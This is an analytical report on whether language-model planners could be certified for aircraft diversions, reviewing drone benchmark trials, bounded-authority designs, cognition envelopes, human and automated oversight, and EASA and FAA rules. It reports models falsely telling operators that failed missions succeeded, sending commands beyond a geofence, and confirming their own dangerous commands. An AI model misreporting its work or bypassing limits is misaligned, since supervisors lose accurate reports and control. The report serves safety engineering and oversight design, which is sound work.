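In the main campaign, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew eight missions five times on each autopilot, producing 863 scored trials. Six missions were routine, such as flying a 60-metre square or returning to the launch point, and two tested safety. Another 174 trials covered further models, a search for a hospital, a long survey and real aircraft.

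The 27 trials on real aircraft used quadcopters weighing less than 250 grams in a 6-metre netted cage. The server limited them to 2 m/s and a height of 3 metres, and a safety pilot held a radio switch that could stop the motors. Twenty-five trials passed. In one task, the model had to roll an imaginary die to choose a compass direction, move one metre that way and land. Models from five providers each did this on both aircraft, but the ten successes took twenty attempts. Ramos Silva and Burke call these flights demonstrations and draw no conclusion from them about flying in the open.

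### Routine missions

Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 percent of their routine trials on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. The first mission asks the drone to hover for about ten seconds before landing, but the original score ignored the length of the hover. When hover length was included, only one model reached 90 percent on ArduPilot and three did on PX4. Each model had about thirty routine trials per autopilot, so four failed hovers were enough to put it below the threshold.

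The hovers lasted between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 were within two seconds of the requested time. A language model has no clock, and in this system it could wait only by sending another command or query. Four status checks would take 2.4 seconds with a model that replies in 0.6 seconds, and 12.4 seconds with one that replies in 3.1 seconds. A mistimed hover is harmless in simulation, but a planner flying a turboprop would have the same problem if asked to hold for ten minutes. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a timed wait command that conventional software would carry out.

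In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the models sent the next command before the drone had finished moving. The server reported success when it accepted a movement command, and the models treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. On the turboprop, the same mistake could start a descent before the aircraft had passed high ground.

A conventional script passed all eight missions on ArduPilot. It also passed all 40 of its runs on PX4 once the researchers had fixed defects in their server, and it was faster than the models. An operator therefore has no reason to use a language model for most of the benchmark, as Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge. The hospital mission is closer to a diversion, because the model must use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return. The models passed 37 of 51 trials of this mission. But "nearest" has a definite answer,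 whereas the turboprop's planner must weigh distance against ice and runway length. The study did not test ambiguous instructions or a change of plan in flight, which would make up much of that planner's work.

The long survey was harder still, with three passes in nine trials. By contrast, when a script started a different 37.8-minute survey, the server completed all 19 steps even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. An applicant who wants to run a planner on the ground could similarly have conventional software on board store the approved plan, so that the turboprop can continue its diversion if the link fails.

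### Failures that the models reported as successes

Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success to the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In 5, the model had repeated a false status from the server. In another 23, it had misinterpreted a true message that sounded like a report of completion, and in the remaining 34 nothing from the server supported the claim. One model's message reported the mission complete and gave the aircraft's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

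Even if all 913 successful trials were reported as successes, more than 6 percent of the success reports (62 of 975) were false. More seriously, a supervisor who investigated only the reported failures would miss half of the real ones, so an applicant could not claim credit for that supervisor's checks.

The remedy is to take the status from the software that tracks the mission. On the turboprop, that software could compare position, altitude and fuel with the plan and alert the supervisor to any difference. It could also check off the steps of an emergency procedure as the aircraft's systems respond. Models omit steps on some runs, which Yuan and colleagues identify as a main target for future work, so a planner's report that a checklist is complete would need the same independent check.

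The models performed much better when the server explicitly reported rejecting a command. In routine trials with at least one such rejection, they passed 10 of 12 on ArduPilot and 12 of 15 on PX4. This is useful for runtime assurance because a monitor that rejects a diversion plan could let the planner try again before switching to the default airport. But the samples are small, and the monitor would still have to switch before the aircraft reached its turning point.

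### Limits outside the model's reach

One safety mission ordered the drone to a point 50 kilometres away, well beyond its geofence. The model declined in 48 of the 110 main trials. In the other 62 it sent the command, and the server rejected it every time. When the researchers flew an out-of-zone mission through a different server with no geofence, the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials, so the models' own refusals did not provide enough protection.

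The 62 refusals are limited evidence about the geofence because the trials all used the same distant destination, and so tested the same few lines of code with much the same input. They did not test whether a fast aircraft close to the boundary would stop in time. The fence also covers only horizontal position, and it does not check commands from other programs connected to the autopilot. On a real quadcopter, the server refused a target 30 metres outside the fence, and the aircraft held its position and then landed normally.

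The server asked the model to confirm dangerous commands. This stopped accidental commands but did not restrain a manipulated model, because the same model gave the command and confirmed it. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend asking a person instead, through a channel that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button on the operator's desk, but have not built one. An applicant should therefore claim no safety credit for a planner's confirmation of its own command.

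The safety layer also had defects. The researchers added the confirmation step to one dangerous command only after a model had used that command in a trial. They wrote all 29 misuse tests themselves, so the tests cover only problems they thought of. AI coding agents wrote the server under the researchers' direction, and 937 tests check its individual functions. A turboprop's monitor would need considerably more than these tests, including requirements traced to tests, measured structural coverage and independent verification.

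### Response times

The median time per turn ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds across models, and there was no upper limit on how long a turn could take. The server's checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds. At 100 m/s, a turboprop would travel 60 to 310 metres during a turn of median length, but just over a centimetre during the checks. An order to cut the motors needs at least two turns. In the real flights, the autopilot's automatic shutdown after landing came 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command to disarm.

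Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that independent, deterministic mechanisms should handle safe stopping and emergency shutdown. A diversion allows more time, but the delays add up if the planner works step by step. Twenty queries about weather, fuel and runways would take 12 to 62 seconds at the median speeds. If conventional software collected the same information in advance, the planner might need only one longer turn.

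Restricting a model to a small command language can make it respond faster. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, a drone system whose model writes short programs using basic instructions such as "take off", "move" and "rotate". TypeFly generates a program in under half a second, about ten times faster than systems that let the model write ordinary code. Programs in a small language are also easier for a monitor to check.

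### Other small drones

Most other recent studies report fewer flights or lower success rates, partly because their models also had to navigate by camera. In *AirNav* (2026), a model trained for the task completed 53 of 200 real-world navigation tasks. It did better than every method it was compared with, including large general-purpose models, whose delays and hardware needs made real-time use difficult. *FlyMirage* (2026) used a model on a ground server to choose each waypoint, while conventional software avoided obstacles. Its drone completed five of ten trials indoors and five of ten outdoors. The turboprop's planner would receive its position and weather as data, so these rates probably overstate how difficult navigation would be for it, and they do not measure its judgement.

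Simulated results vary just as widely. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) ran open models on local computers with PX4, and the best pair completed 40 percent of its simulated missions before the researchers moved it to a real quadcopter. Another model in the study failed because only 38 percent of its commands were valid. Several models had perfect success rates in *α³-Bench* (2026), but that benchmark did not include an autopilot, so the models never faced the delays and misleading status messages that caused many of the failures Ramos Silva and Burke reported. *PEACE* (2026) tried 108 prompts in simulation to find recurring kinds of failure, not to measure a success rate.

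The design most promising for certification uses the language model only to translate a request into a formal specification, which states precisely where the drone must go, by when, and which areas it must avoid. A conventional solver then computes a route that meets the specification. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) reports an outdoor test of this design, in which a DJI Matrice 300, a commercial quadcopter, flew a search-and-rescue patrol and covered the search areas within the time limit. An operator could inspect such a specification before take-off. However, if the model mistranslates the request, the solver will produce a valid route for the wrong mission, and one successful patrol is very little evidence of how often that would happen.

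### Passenger and cargo aircraft

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) observed that most research used language models for isolated parts of small drones and had largely neglected medium- and long-range aircraft. The few published tests on larger aircraft since then have given language models an advisory or listening role.

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran the test that most resembles the generator failure. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two emergency scenarios, once with an AI assistant on an iPad and once without. The assistant searches manuals and checklists and gives guidance within seconds, but the pilot makes every decision. The team was still analysing the results in January 2026. The results should show whether the assistant reduces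 workload and helps pilots diagnose failures, which matters for an EASA Level 1 system, but not how safe an aircraft would be if it followed the advice with nobody on board.

An earlier advisory tool, *LeRAAT* (2025), combined live aircraft data, weather and manuals in a flight simulator. Professional pilots gave encouraging feedback, and the researchers expect the greatest benefit in private flying, where pilots usually have less training. The tool did not yet use notices about airport closures and hazards, which a diversion planner would almost certainly need.

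Merlin Labs, a US company, is working towards FAA certification of a system that flies a Cessna Caravan. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, CNN's Muntean describes a flight on which a language-processing model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller. The aircraft turned only after the test pilot said "Authorize". The language model therefore seems to be an interface to the flight system, not a planner. Merlin's hundreds of test flights may support approval of that narrower use.

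More capable AI has flown fighters. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a converted F-16 under human supervision. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes training an agent for the X-62A in hours on billions of simulated missions. Such an agent has practised its task extensively in a simulator its developer controls. An applicant using a general-purpose language model has neither advantage, so success with fighters is weak evidence for a language-model planner.

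### How an authority could use these results

Flight trials are better at revealing failures than at showing that failures are rare. A single false report of success proves that the hazard exists, so an authority could require every applicant to address it in the hazard assessment. The same applies to mistimed holds and to commands that a model wrongly treats as complete. These problems would persist if the planner were moved to a larger aircraft, because they come from the model and its connection to the autopilot, not from the quadcopter.

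The pass rates are much less useful. Five trials per mission are far too few to show that a system meets any of the relevant reliability targets, and the tested system changed during the study. Ramos Silva and Burke loosened some scoring limits, fixed defects in their server and flew some of the failed trials again. In the hospital mission, 27 trials failed in the first scored round, but only 14 did after they fixed three defects. The long survey went from one pass to three when they raised the limits on turns and cost.

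Flying only the failures again raises the score even if nobody has fixed anything. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of the time and gets a second attempt after each failure:

reported pass rate = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.96

The researchers did not repeat every failure, so the actual effect was probably smaller, and they describe the affected rates as upper estimates. They also reflew 17 successful trials without scoring them, and 14 passed again, which gives some idea of the variation. For certification, the applicant would have to set the configuration and pass criteria before testing, then count every trial.

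Ramos Silva and Burke say a risk assessment must come before any flight outside a cage, and the caged flights could help an operator prepare one for a small drone. Ramos Silva and Burke also call for testing by an independent party.

### Models small enough to carry

An applicant needs a model that stays the same after approval, but the strongest models in the trials ran in their providers' data centres, where the provider controls any change. A small model with public weights is easy to freeze and carry on board, but those in the study planned badly. Three models with up to eight billion parameters, running on a laptop on the ground, passed only 5 of 24 trials. In two of those passes, the model ordered a forbidden flight and the server blocked it. A fourth model produced no reply.

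The researchers suspected that the interface was part of the problem. The descriptions of all 98 commands and queries took up about 23,000 tokens and filled 60 to 73 percent of the text that these models could read at once. They tested shorter lists on five missions, with three trials of each:

| Model | Passes out of 15, all 98 commands | Fixed set of 25 | Model searches for the commands it needs |
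|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Gemma clearly improved with the shorter command lists, and some of its gain came from timing. No trial failed because a command was missing from those lists. The models' own mistakes were the main cause of failure, so a simpler interface alone would not make these models good planners.

Small drones have little onboard memory for larger models. *OnFly* (2026) ran its vision-language system on a quadcopter's onboard computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and demonstrated it on four real tasks, including following a pedestrian. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights would fill that memory. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce the model to 4 gigabytes, but the loss of precision could change its plans. The drone in *LLM-Driven Self-Refinement for Embodied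 Drone Task Planning* (2025) carried the same type of computer, but its language model ran on a remote server.

Ramos Silva and Burke tested seven more models through a commercial service, including a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, and found that as a group they behaved like the main eleven. The Qwen model's weights are public, so an applicant could freeze a copy. At one byte per weight, it would need 235 gigabytes of memory and several powerful processors. A turboprop could carry that equipment but might not have enough electricity to run it after a generator failure. The applicant would also have to certify the processors and would still lack the developer's training records.

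*AirNav*'s comparison with larger models suggests that training a small model for one task may be a better compromise. The diversion model described earlier would also have the advantage of training data that the applicant controls. But 53 successes in 200 tasks is still a poor result, and no flight trial has yet combined a model small enough for a drone with planning good enough for an emergency.

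## How much authority a language-model planner could be given

The language models tested so far make too many mistakes in emergencies for a certification authority to rely on their judgement, so an applicant has more to gain from restricting what a bad plan can do. A design with bounded authority limits which decisions a component can put into effect, whatever it outputs. If the turboprop's planner can only pick one of four listed airports, it cannot send the aircraft anywhere else. Unlike a monitor, this kind of bound does not have to recognise a dangerous command, because the planner has no way to give one.

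### Six designs, from advice to direct control

The table orders six designs by what the planner can put into effect. It lists the DAL that the planner itself would need, assuming the worst possible diversion would be catastrophic.

| Design | On the turboprop | Worst failure condition left | Planner's DAL | Would EASA's draft allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a person | Compares airports; a person chooses one and enters the route | Minor if the person can check the advice in time, otherwise up to catastrophic | D, otherwise up to A | Yes, if the effect is minor |
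| Propose a plan | Prepares a route that the autopilot flies once a person accepts it | The same | D, otherwise up to A | Yes, if the authority gives credit for the person's check |
| Choose a pre-verified plan | Picks one of several routes that conventional software has checked | Minor, as long as every listed route stays safe | D | Probably |
| Compose a plan from typed actions | Arranges permitted steps, which software checks | Catastrophic, if a dangerous combination passes the checks | C or higher; D if the checks carry the whole hazard | Only on a lenient reading |
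| Issue commands continuously | Sends headings and altitudes throughout the flight | Catastrophic | C or higher, with a guard at A | Very unlikely |
| Control the aircraft directly | Moves the control surfaces and throttles | Catastrophic | A | No |

Advice and proposals have the same entries because in both designs the planner's output reaches the autopilot only through a person. A mistake gets through more easily in a proposal, because the person can accept the finished plan by pressing a button. With advice, they still have to choose an airport and enter a route.

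EASA's draft does not make clear how much authority a planner that composes its own plans could have. Even if a guard checks the plans, the aircraft development rules require DAL C for the planner, which is stricter than the draft's limit of DAL D. The design therefore fits the draft only if the checks alone fully mitigate the hazard.

A planner that issues commands continuously has far more opportunities to fail than one that submits complete plans. Its commands are also harder to check, because software can examine a complete diversion plan before the aircraft turns but receives continuous heading commands one at a time. Direct control is impractical regardless of certification, because a language model responds far too slowly to stabilise an aircraft.

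Companies are starting with advice. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reports that Airbus sees documentation and pilot assistance as the first uses of its agreement with Mistral, a French developer of language models. Designs with more authority may take much longer. Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems, or for Level 3 systems that people can override. He said systems that people cannot override are expected in 2050. These dates are forecasts and do not bind EASA.

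### A typed plan that separate software checks

The drone system in *PEACE*, from the University of Bern and the Italian institute AI4I, uses a language model to plan missions from a fixed catalogue of actions. The model normally runs once per mission. Its prompt contains the request, the aircraft's state and the objects the cameras have located. It replies with a short explanation and an ordered list of actions, each with parameters of a fixed type, such as a distance in metres. For the request "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the plan is takeoff(5) followed by forward(3). Conventional software carries out the actions in order and calls the model again only if one fails.

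A separate program checks every movement command before the autopilot receives it. If the requested altitude is outside the permitted band, the program changes it to a permitted value. If the destination is outside a fence around the take-off point, the program cancels the action and reports the failure to the model. The model then gets a limited number of attempts to write a new plan. Both checks use only geometry, so engineers can verify them without examining the model.

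The researchers tried 108 requests in simulation, 100 from eight kinds of task and eight that broke a safety rule. The model planned most reliably when it could copy numbers, such as coordinates, straight from the request into an action. It also divided geometric paths into the right waypoints if the request gave the shape and side lengths. Some of its plans broke the required format or a rule in the prompt, and the software caught them. Searches for an object could fail because the cameras never identified it with enough certainty. In missions with several dependent steps, one undetected failure could spoil every later step. The experiment shows that the design is workable, but without success rates it doesn't show how often the design works.

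The main attraction for an applicant is that software can inspect the whole plan before the aircraft acts. Investigators can also read the plan afterwards, alongside the recorded result of each step. The turboprop would need stricter checks than the drone.

The software would have to simulate each complete plan when the planner proposes it, because actions that pass separate checks can be dangerous together. Suppose the turboprop's catalogue has eight actions, including "switch off an electrical load" and "fly to a waypoint". Switching off what remains of the ice protection may be acceptable in clear air, and flying through light icing may be acceptable with the protection on, but a plan that does both could bring the aircraft down. Engineers cannot verify every combination in advance, because eight actions allow 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ten-step sequences, even before counting the choices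 of parameters.

Correcting an altitude automatically could also be dangerous. If the planner asks for 6,000 feet to stay below the ice and the software raises this to 9,000 feet to clear a ridge, the aircraft will fly through the ice. Rejecting the plan would be safer, because any replacement would go through all the checks again.

The drone's software also requests a new plan only when an action fails. If the destination's runway closes while the turboprop is on its way, the step "fly to the airport" has not failed, so the software would not request a new plan. The researchers acknowledge this weakness in the case of obstacles that appear during a mission. On the turboprop, conventional software would need to monitor weather reports and airport notices and treat a relevant change as a failed step.

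### Testing a decision against outside evidence

A plan can stay within every physical limit and still be a poor decision. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking for such plans with a cognition envelope, a program outside the language model that compares a decision with independent evidence, then accepts it, rejects it or refers it to a person. The paper argues that a model reviewing its own plan may repeat the false assumption that produced it, but does not compare self-review with the envelope.

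Their example is a search for a missing person with small drones. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a hat, a GPT-4 model describes it, judges whether it is relevant, and proposes areas to search next. The envelope has its own map of where the person is likely to be. A conventional program computes the map from how far the person could have walked over the terrain, and from how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. It then compares the proposed area with the best one:

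ratio = score of the proposed area / score of the best area

The program divides the proposed area's score by the best area's score, so scores of 0.06 and 0.10 give a ratio of 0.6. It uses this ratio as well as the area's rank because an area can rank second out of fifty and still be far less likely than the first. The program accepts the plan if both the ratio and the rank are high enough. If at least one of them reaches a lower threshold, a person reviews the plan, and otherwise the program rejects it. A second check is meant to stop searches that would use too much flying time or battery power.

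The researchers wrote ten search scenarios, five of them based on real incidents, and varied the clue, the conditions and the time since the last sighting. The language model judged the relevance of 57 out of 60 clues correctly. It rejected all ten irrelevant clues but missed three relevant ones, and in one scenario it failed to identify campfire smoke as significant. The next table shows how the envelope handled the resulting search plans before it added the clue to its map.

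| Position of the clue | Accepted | Referred to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the person could plausibly be | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope rejected plans from remote clues almost nine times as often, so its decisions clearly depend on the evidence. However, Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues did not compare those decisions with correct answers, and a remote clue can be genuine. The results therefore don't show how many rejected plans were wrong, or how many wrong plans the envelope accepted. The trials involved no flights, and the paper reports 350 trials in one place and 360 in another.

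When the program added the clue to its map before checking the plan, it accepted more plans based on both near and remote clues. This is sensible if the clue is genuine, but the language model decides whether it is. If the model mistook a stranger's hat for the missing person's, the map would shift towards the hat and the envelope could approve a search there. The model made no such mistake with the ten irrelevant clues, but ten trials, even if independent, are too few to rule out an error rate of 26 percent. The paper acknowledges that the envelope and the model may rely on overlapping evidence.

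An envelope for diversions could score every airport in range for the chance of a safe landing, and accept the planner's choice only if its score were close to the best. The computing time would probably be acceptable, since the search program took from three seconds to a minute per case, depending on the size of the region. The envelope would need to raise its thresholds when the evidence is poor, because a wrong diversion may be impossible to reverse. The search program instead lowers its thresholds when the map is uncertain, which makes sense for a search because exploring an unlikely area only takes time.

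### What can be wrong with a reachable airport

Suppose the turboprop's planner rejects the short, wet runway nearby and chooses the better airport forty minutes farther on. That choice could involve errors about calculations or recorded facts, or errors of judgement.

| Problem with the chosen airport | Can a deterministic check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The runway is too short when wet | Yes, from the airport database and the aircraft's performance data |
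| The aircraft lacks the fuel to get there | Yes, from fuel, wind and distance |
| The runway is closed | Yes, if the notice has a coded field for closures; not reliably if it is free text |
| The weather will be too bad on arrival | In part: software can apply the forecast but can't be sure that the forecast is right |
| Air traffic control has not cleared the route | Yes, but deciding whether to go anyway needs judgement |
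| Another airport offers a better balance of ice, distance and electrical load | No, unless engineers agree on a formula for that balance |

Whether the check catches an unsafe plan can depend on whether it uses present or predicted visibility. Suppose an aircraft is 40 minutes from an airport where visibility is 3,000 metres, and it needs 800 metres to land. If visibility falls by 500 metres every ten minutes, it will be 1,000 metres on arrival, which is enough. If it falls by 600 metres every ten minutes, it will be 600 metres, which is too low. A check on present visibility would pass the plan in both cases. A check on predicted visibility would reject it in the second case, but only if the prediction is accurate to within a few hundred metres.

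Software can easily check whether air traffic control has approved the new route, but clearance also raises a legal question, because a captain may depart from a clearance in an emergency if safety demands it. The turboprop has no captain on board, so somebody has to decide in advance whether its planner, its conventional software or only its supervisor may do the same. Yi raises this problem for air taxis in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), and argues that aviation must define the authority under which intelligent machines operate as well as certify the machines.

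The same errors have different consequences in different designs. If the planner only advises, every error reaches the supervisor, who has to notice it. If conventional software first prepares a list of checked routes, the planner cannot choose the short runway, an unreachable airport or a runway with a coded closure. It can still choose a poor compromise between ice and distance, but only among routes that passed the checks. If the planner composes its own route, the software can run the same checks afterwards, but must also check for new errors, such as starting a descent too early. If the planner sends headings one by one, the software may be unable to determine which airport the planner has chosen, and can't check the runway until late in the flight.

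In the worst emergencies, a planner that can only choose from the list of checked routes may have nothing to choose from. If twelve airports were in range and none passed every check, a captain would look for the least bad one and perhaps accept a runway slightly shorter than the rules require. The designer must therefore provide a fixed rule for an empty list or refer the decision to a person.

### Human acceptance as a bound

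Requiring a person to accept every plan seems the simplest limit on the planner's authority, but it works only if the person has time to check each plan. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and the turboprop can turn back only within the next twelve. One supervisor could check two such plans in time, but not three. A single area of icing may affect several of the supervisor's aircraft, so emergencies are likely to happen together.

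The designer also has to decide what happens if the supervisor doesn't answer. If the aircraft waits for approval and flies to the default airport when none comes, the supervisor limits what the planner can do. If the aircraft follows the plan unless somebody objects, a supervisor who is too busy to respond in effect approves everything. The planner has much more authority under the second arrangement, and an applicant who called both "human oversight" would be hiding that difference.

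Even with enough time, people tend to rely too heavily on automation. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored less well than people without one. They missed events the aid did not point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and reliable instruments. A language model's fluent explanation of its choice could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Nobody appears to have measured how often a supervisor of several aircraft would accept a bad diversion from a language-model planner.

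Improving the planner could weaken the supervisor's check, because supervisors would struggle to stay alert for bad plans they almost never see. Suppose a fleet needs 300 diversions a year, shared among 100 supervisors, and one plan in 100 is bad. Each supervisor would handle three diversions a year and see a bad plan about once in 33 years. The operator could have supervisors practise on deliberately bad plans in a simulator, or ask them to choose an airport before they see the planner's choice. The second method gives a more independent check but takes up the time that the planner was supposed to save.

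The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI any operational authority in safety-critical work given the current state of the technology. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and that regulators should avoid rules that could be read as granting AI even limited authority. The association also considers black-box systems unsuitable and warns that AI may invent solutions without telling the user. Its position would permit an adviser, or a planner whose proposals take effect only if a person accepts them. It would rule out a planner that independently chose from a list of safe routes, although such a planner might be less dangerous than a persuasive adviser to an overloaded pilot.

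Pilots have an interest in keeping decisions for themselves, but the association's concern about opaque systems is well founded, because nobody can trace a plan back through a language model's weights. Its insistence that humans make the decisions is harder to defend as a general safety rule, since the F-16's ground collision system already overrides pilots. That system makes one narrow decision with conventional software, so it supports giving machines limited authority but doesn't show that a language model should have it.

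People may be better at reviewing the planner's record than at catching individual mistakes. In an air traffic control example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), experienced controllers continually test the AI, compare notes across sectors to find common errors, and decide in which situations to use it. Engineers then trace the causes of the errors. A similar group at a cargo operator might notice that the planner often overlooks standing water and withdraw its authority on wet nights. This would protect later flights but not the first flight harmed by the mistake.

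### Oversight when no person is supervising

For highly automated flights, EASA's draft guidance assigns supervision to an independent operational oversight system. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, this system monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, distinguishes "remote oversight", in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, from "delegated oversight", in which the independent system takes over the monitoring role from a human.

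On the turboprop, the oversight system could recalculate fuel and landing distance, track airport notices, compare the aircraft's position with the accepted plan, and divert the aircraft to the default airport if necessary. It would monitor every aircraft at once, and neither fatigue nor a well-written explanation would affect its checks. The drone server that Ramos Silva and Burke built has only some of these functions, since it restricts the model but does not alert the operator.

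An oversight system of this kind can replace a person for everything in the airport table that software can calculate, but it cannot easily replace a person's judgement about, for example, how to weigh ice against distance. If engineers used a second language model for this, the oversight system would no longer be technologically independent of the planner and would need assurance of its own. If they used conventional software, they would first have to write down what good judgement consists of.

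In practice, the planner's authority should match what the oversight system can check. When a supervisor is available, the planner could propose any route that passes the checks. When no supervisor is available, it could choose only from pre-verified routes, where a poor choice wastes time and fuel but does not endanger the aircraft. Conventional software would have to switch between these modes, because a planner that could extend its own authority would not be bounded.

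### What the bounds leave for a language model to do

The bounds that make a planner easier to certify also remove much of its value. If conventional software has already found four safe routes, a simple rule can pick the shortest, needs no learning assurance and always gives a predictable answer. A cognition envelope has the same problem, because a program that can score airports well enough to check the planner's choice could choose the highest-scoring airport itself.

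The best reply is that a language model is most useful for interpretation, which can be valuable even when the model has very little authority. In the missing-person search, the language model could recognise a hat in a photograph, which was not possible with the map.

One use for the planner is to interpret instructions that nobody anticipated. A supervisor might type, "Put it down somewhere that can repair a generator tomorrow, but keep away from the coast." The planner could turn this into two conditions, which conventional software would show to the supervisor and apply to the list of safe routes. If the planner misunderstood, the aircraft might land at an inconvenient airport, but that airport would still have passed the safety checks.

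The case for using a language-model planner is stronger for free-text notices, because conventional software handles them badly and they sometimes matter for safety. The designer could let the planner remove airports from the list but never add them. For example, the planner might remove an airport after reading that it has standing water or no fire service at night. A minimum number of routes would have to remain, so that a faulty planner could not remove them all. If there were four safe routes and the minimum were two, the planner could at worst remove the best two.

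The drone server in Ramos Silva and Burke's study already gives the model more freedom to be cautious than to take risks. When data from the aircraft is out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement or add energy, but still accepts those that recover the aircraft. It also never requires a confirmation code for an emergency landing or return to the launch point. In a diversion, however, removing an airport is not always the cautious choice. If the remaining airports are much farther away, the aircraft spends longer in the air on one generator. Conventional software would therefore have to limit how much flying time a removal could add.

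The benefit could be substantial. Suppose one diversion in 50 would otherwise go to an airport that a free-text remark shows is unsafe, and the planner notices nine out of ten such remarks. Dangerous choices would fall to one in 500. Under EASA's draft, the applicant would get no credit for that improvement and would still have to reduce the one-in-50 risk to an acceptable level by other means, such as a coded notice or a call to the airport. Passengers and people on the ground would benefit from the planner anyway, provided the operator did not relax those other protections because the planner seemed to work well.

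This reply does not cover emergencies in which no route passes the checks. A language model's broad knowledge might help most in those cases, for example by suggesting a disused military runway missing from the airport database. No deterministic check could confirm that the runway was still usable, but a supervisor with enough time could phone someone nearby or look at recent satellite images before accepting the suggestion. Without a supervisor, the aircraft would have to follow its fixed rule for choosing the least bad airport, even if the language model had found a better one.

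## The evidence an applicant would need to present

The most promising design for the turboprop lets the planner choose only among routes that conventional software has already checked. No authority has a standard list of evidence for such a planner, so the applicant would have to agree on one with the authority for its own project. Most of that evidence would concern the equipment around the language model.

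### Special conditions and issue papers

EASA already has a special condition for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which it wrote after receiving a proposal to put a deep neural network in an aircraft system. EASA found that its rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover ethics or explainability, which is how well people can understand a system's output. The condition sets no new safety target but requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's concept paper, which makes that guidance binding on the project.

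The turboprop's maker could not use this condition as it stands, because it is built around the first issue of the concept paper, which covers only systems that assist a person. EASA would presumably write a similar condition around the third issue, and might do so fairly quickly. An important special condition normally needs at least three weeks of public consultation, but EASA skipped this in 2022 because the public had already commented on the concept paper. The third issue has also had ten weeks of consultation, and EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

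The FAA settles such questions in issue papers, which record the problem and the positions of the applicant and the FAA. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item. Some issue papers lead to a special condition, which adds a requirement, while others settle a means of compliance for an existing requirement. The turboprop's maker mostly needs the second kind, for section 25.1309.

Such an agreement helps only one applicant and can take a long time. The *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in February, would make the FAA publish expected timelines for each stage and turn recurring issue papers into public policy. An applicant still couldn't sue over a missed date, because the bill creates no new legal right and rules out judicial review.

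### Drone operations and military aircraft

In Europe and many other countries, an operator seeking approval for a small drone's operation follows the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by a group of aviation authorities called JARUS. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two ratings give one of six assurance levels. At the lowest level, the operator can declare that it meets most of the safety objectives, while at the highest an independent party has to check that it does. The operator must also show that a drone out of control would not reach more crowded areas nearby.

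This suits a language-model planner, because the operator can reduce the risk by choosing where to fly. If a planner sends a two-kilogram drone to the wrong end of an empty quarry, nobody gets hurt, provided an independent geofence keeps the drone inside. The operator would have to prove little about how the planner makes decisions. The operator would need much stronger evidence to fly the same drone over a city.

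In the United States, operators still need individual waivers for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) describes the proposed Part 108 as a unified, risk-based replacement for these waivers. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) explains that flights would normally stay below 400 feet, in an FAA-approved area, and that operators with larger aircraft or fleets would need a certificate. The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that it had not appeared by 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. Until the FAA publishes the rule, a drone maker can't know what evidence it will require for a planner.

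Military aircraft follow a third route. The state that wants to fly them also runs the authority that approves them, and that authority can accept a risk that a civil authority would refuse if the mission justifies it. But Capdevila Llompart (2023) found in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* that the military has done less than civil aviation to prepare rules for AI. Her thesis examines a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement. A military applicant would therefore probably borrow EASA's objectives and negotiate the rest in military certification review items.

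The first aircraft approved with a language-model planner will probably be a small drone flying over empty ground. Among aircraft as large as the turboprop, the first could well be military. Neither approval would help much in certifying a civil freighter, because the drone's would depend on the empty ground and the military aircraft's on a different tolerance of risk. Records of how the planners behaved in service would be more useful.

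### Claim 1: no choice by the planner has more than a minor effect

The turboprop's maker could organise its evidence as an assurance case with four claims. Suppose conventional software gives the planner four checked routes, from which the planner picks one by number and may change its choice once. If no valid reply arrives within 16 seconds, the aircraft flies to the default airport.

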